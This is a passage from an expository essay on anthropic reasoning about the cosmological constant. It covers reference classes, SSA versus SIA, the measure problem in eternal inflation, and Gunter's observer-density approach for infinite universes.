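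Counting stars also leaves out Boltzmann brains, and the calculations usually leave out universes that differ from ours in other ways. *The Cold Big-Bang Cosmology as a Counter-example to Several Anthropic Arguments* (2001) considers universes where stars form before even a large cosmological constant could prevent it. Life in those universes could tolerate a constant about 17 orders of magnitude larger than ours. If such universes are common, our constant is far more unusual than any of the calculations suggests. Martel and colleagues avoid the problem by conditioning their prediction on the observed values of the other constants, which amounts to choosing a reference class.

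### Which assumption to blame

Even if the 0.5% is correct, it depends on a theory (a flat distribution of cosmological constants across universes otherwise like ours), a reference class (everyone who lives near a star in any of those universes) and the assumption that we are typical of that class. Changing any one of these removes the problem.

| Change | Chance of a value as low as ours |
|---|---|
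| None | 0.5% |
| Theory: universes spread evenly over the energy scale of empty space | 39% |
| Class: only people who have measured our value | 100% |
| Typicality: we are among the 1% of observers with the smallest constants | 52% |

The 39% comes from Sorini and colleagues. The constant is proportional to the fourth power of the energy scale, so if universes are spread evenly over the energy scale, their values of the constant cluster near zero. Choosing between an even spread over the constant and an even spread over the energy scale is the same problem as in Bertrand's paradox with the dropped needle. Sorini and colleagues see no independent reason to spread universes evenly over the energy scale, which also requires that the constant is never negative, and they warn against picking a prior because it gives the desired answer.

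Friederich explains what is wrong with the 100%. If we include the measured value in our background information, everyone we could be has measured it, and we can't credit any theory with predicting it, so we have to set the measurement aside. He doubted that we could set aside the fact that we are human, because too much else depends on it. The constant is a better case, since nobody knew its value until the late 1990s. The flat prior describes ignorance that physicists really had, unlike the ignorance of one's birth rank in the doomsday argument.

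Assuming that we are atypical can look just as arbitrary, but Azhar shows that the data alone do not always count against it. Take a three-region version of the universe of red and blue cycles, in which each region has a chance *p* of containing observers and you see red. Suppose one theory has a single red region and we are typical of those who see red. The likelihood is *p*. Suppose another theory has two red regions and we are typical of all observers, whatever colour they see. The likelihood is

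(2/3) × *p* × (*p*² − 3*p* + 3).

The first combination does better if *p* is 0.9 (0.90 to 0.67), but the second does better if *p* is 0.5 (0.58 to 0.50). So which assumption about typicality does better can depend on how often regions contain observers, and cosmologists don't know how often they do.

Sorini and colleagues remark that their calculation is the same whether the other universes exist or are merely possible. This is true under SIA but not under SSA. Suppose there is only one universe, and chance gave it a constant anywhere from zero to 100,000 times ours, with every value equally likely. Under SIA, values that lead to more observers get more weight, so the chance of a value as low as ours is still 0.5%. Under SSA, with only that universe's observers in the reference class, each value that leads to any observers keeps its prior probability. If the universe is large enough to contain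 observers whatever the constant is, the chance of a value as low as ours is then one in 100,000.

Under SSA, our small constant is therefore evidence for a real multiverse over a single universe with a random constant, by about 500 to 1. Under SIA, the measurement is equally likely on both hypotheses. Neither result would favor the multiverse over a theory that fixed the constant outright. Sorini and colleagues mention a proposal by Lombriser that puts the vacuum energy at 70.4% of the universe's total energy, very close to the measured share.

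### The same pockets in a different order

Every share so far depends on being able to say what fraction of universes have a given value of the constant. Inflation, the theory behind most multiverse proposals, makes that difficult. It describes a burst of extremely fast expansion that many cosmologists think came just before the hot Big Bang. In many versions, inflation ends in some places and continues in others, and the inflating space grows faster than it disappears. Inflation then produces new pocket universes forever, and in some theories the constants of nature take random values in each.

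*Does a Fine-Tuned Universe Tell Us Anything About God?* (2025) compares this to poker hands being dealt continuously everywhere, so that somebody gets a royal flush. Unlike the odds of a royal flush, odds across infinitely many pocket universes can't be calculated without first choosing how to count the pockets.

Call a pocket red if its constant is no larger than ours and blue if it is larger, and suppose that there are infinitely many of each. Number the red ones R1, R2, R3 and so on, and the blue ones B1, B2, B3 and so on. We can list them in different orders:

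- R1, B1, R2, B2, R3, B3, … After 300 pockets, 150 are red, and the share stays at one half.
- R1, R2, B1, R3, R4, B2, … After 300 pockets, 200 are red, and the share stays at two thirds.

Both lists contain every pocket exactly once. Other lists would give 0.5% or 99.5%. If the number of pockets were finite, the order would not matter, because every list would end with the same total.

Physicists call the question of how to weight infinitely many regions the measure problem. One natural approach is to count everything that has happened up to some date, calculate the share of each kind, and see what that share approaches as the date moves later. This can heavily bias the count toward pockets where observers appear early. Suppose each billion years produces twice as many new pockets as the one before, half of them red and half blue. Observers appear one billion years after a red pocket forms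 and eleven billion years after a blue one forms. At any date, red pockets with observers outnumber blue ones by 2<sup>10</sup>, or about 1,000 to 1, because most pockets are young and observers have not yet appeared in most of the blue ones. If we instead follow each pocket until its observers appear, the two kinds are equally common. There is also no unique way to define "the same date" across an expanding universe, and *The Universe Learning Itself* (2025) notes that different choices can give different answers, with no consensus on the right one.

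*Eternal inflation near inflection points* (2025) is more optimistic, saying that most approaches lead to similar conclusions. In its model, a finite patch of one kind of universe contains infinitely many patches of two other kinds, neither of which contains the first kind. It infers that the first kind is improbable. This inference is natural, but containment alone doesn't establish it. If infinitely many hens each lay infinitely many eggs, we can still number the hens and eggs and pair them one to one, with none left over. To say that eggs are more common, we need a rule for counting, such as counting farm by farm.

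Martel and colleagues admitted in a footnote that they had not thought through the case of infinite universes, and suggested counting astronomers per fixed amount of ordinary matter. This lets us compare two universes that are alike until the constant begins to matter, but we still need to know how common each kind is. *Anthropic prediction for Lambda and the Q catastrophe* defines the prior as proportional to the volume where the constant has a given value, and under eternal inflation that volume is infinite. Weinberg's argument that zero isn't special supports a flat prior only if the rule for counting doesn't depend on the constant.

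Some proposed rules for counting observers do depend on the constant. Under one, called the causal patch, we count only the observers in the region from which light could ever reach a chosen spot. That region is finite, and it is smaller when the constant is larger. Barnes and colleagues applied this rule to the same simulations, and the share of observers with our value or lower rose from 1.9% to 86%. The median constant fell from 59 times ours to about a third of ours. Sorini and colleagues object that people could live in two galaxies in our own universe that are too far apart ever to have been in contact. Supporters of the rule have reasons from quantum gravity for ignoring what no single observer could see. The choice of rule affects the prediction more than anything astronomers are likely to learn about star formation.

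### One fish from an endless lake

Gunter (2019), in *Anthropic reasoning in infinite worlds*, compares having one experience to catching one fish. Suppose 90% of the fish are large in half the lakes, and only 10% are large in the other half. If you catch a large fish, you should be 90% confident that you are at a lake of the first kind. But if every lake contains infinitely many large fish and infinitely many small ones, dividing one number by the other doesn't give a proportion. A real angler could consider only the fish near her boat, but an observer can't do the same because she doesn't know where she is among all the observers.

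Gunter writes both SSA and SIA as the probability of an observer-moment's world times a weight μ, and argues that the choice of μ is the only part of such a theory that doesn't follow from the laws of probability. In an infinite universe, the weights add up to infinity under SIA and are all zero under SSA, which divides by the size of the reference class.

To fix this, Gunter replaces the number of observers with their density. The density is calculated by dividing the number of observers inside a ball around any point by the ball's volume, then letting the ball grow. If it settles to one value, that value is the same wherever the ball is centred, provided there is a limit to how tightly observers can be packed. A single experience can then be evidence again, because an orderly experience favours a universe in which orderly experiences are dense.

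The shape of the growing region can matter, however. Suppose that observers on an infinite plane fill only the directions within five degrees of north, south, east and west from some point. Growing circles centred on that point give a density of 1/9, or 11%. Growing squares centred there give 8.7% if their sides face the four directions, and 16% if they are turned by 45 degrees. Gunter prefers circles because they favour no direction, which seems reasonable unless the laws of physics favour one.

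Even circles fail to give a limiting density in a universe of alternating empty and inhabited rings, each with the same area as everything inside it. If an empty disc is surrounded by an inhabited ring, the density is 1/2. Each empty ring then halves the density, and each inhabited ring moves it halfway to 1, which gives 1/2, 1/4, 5/8, 5/16, 21/32, 21/64, and so on. The density never settles, because it keeps alternating between values close to 2/3 and 1/3. Gunter thinks our universe is very unlikely to have a structure like this.

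Comparing universes also requires a common unit of volume. Universes with different cosmological constants expand at different rates, so the number of observers per cubic light year depends on when we count. Counting observers per unit of matter avoids this problem, as long as both universes contain the same kind of matter. Gunter faces a harder version of this problem when asking why space has three dimensions. Life might be possible in two dimensions, and simple rules on a one-dimensional row of cells can carry out any computation. A flat region has no three-dimensional volume, so by that measure observers in two dimensions would be infinitely more densely packed than we are, and we should be astonished not to be among them.

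To remove this bias, Gunter suggests measuring a region by how much information it can hold. A cell that holds one bit then counts the same whether it is in a row or a grid. This works only if there is a limit to the information a region can hold. There may be no limit if space is continuous, because writing down the exact position of one particle on a metre-long line would generally take infinitely many digits.
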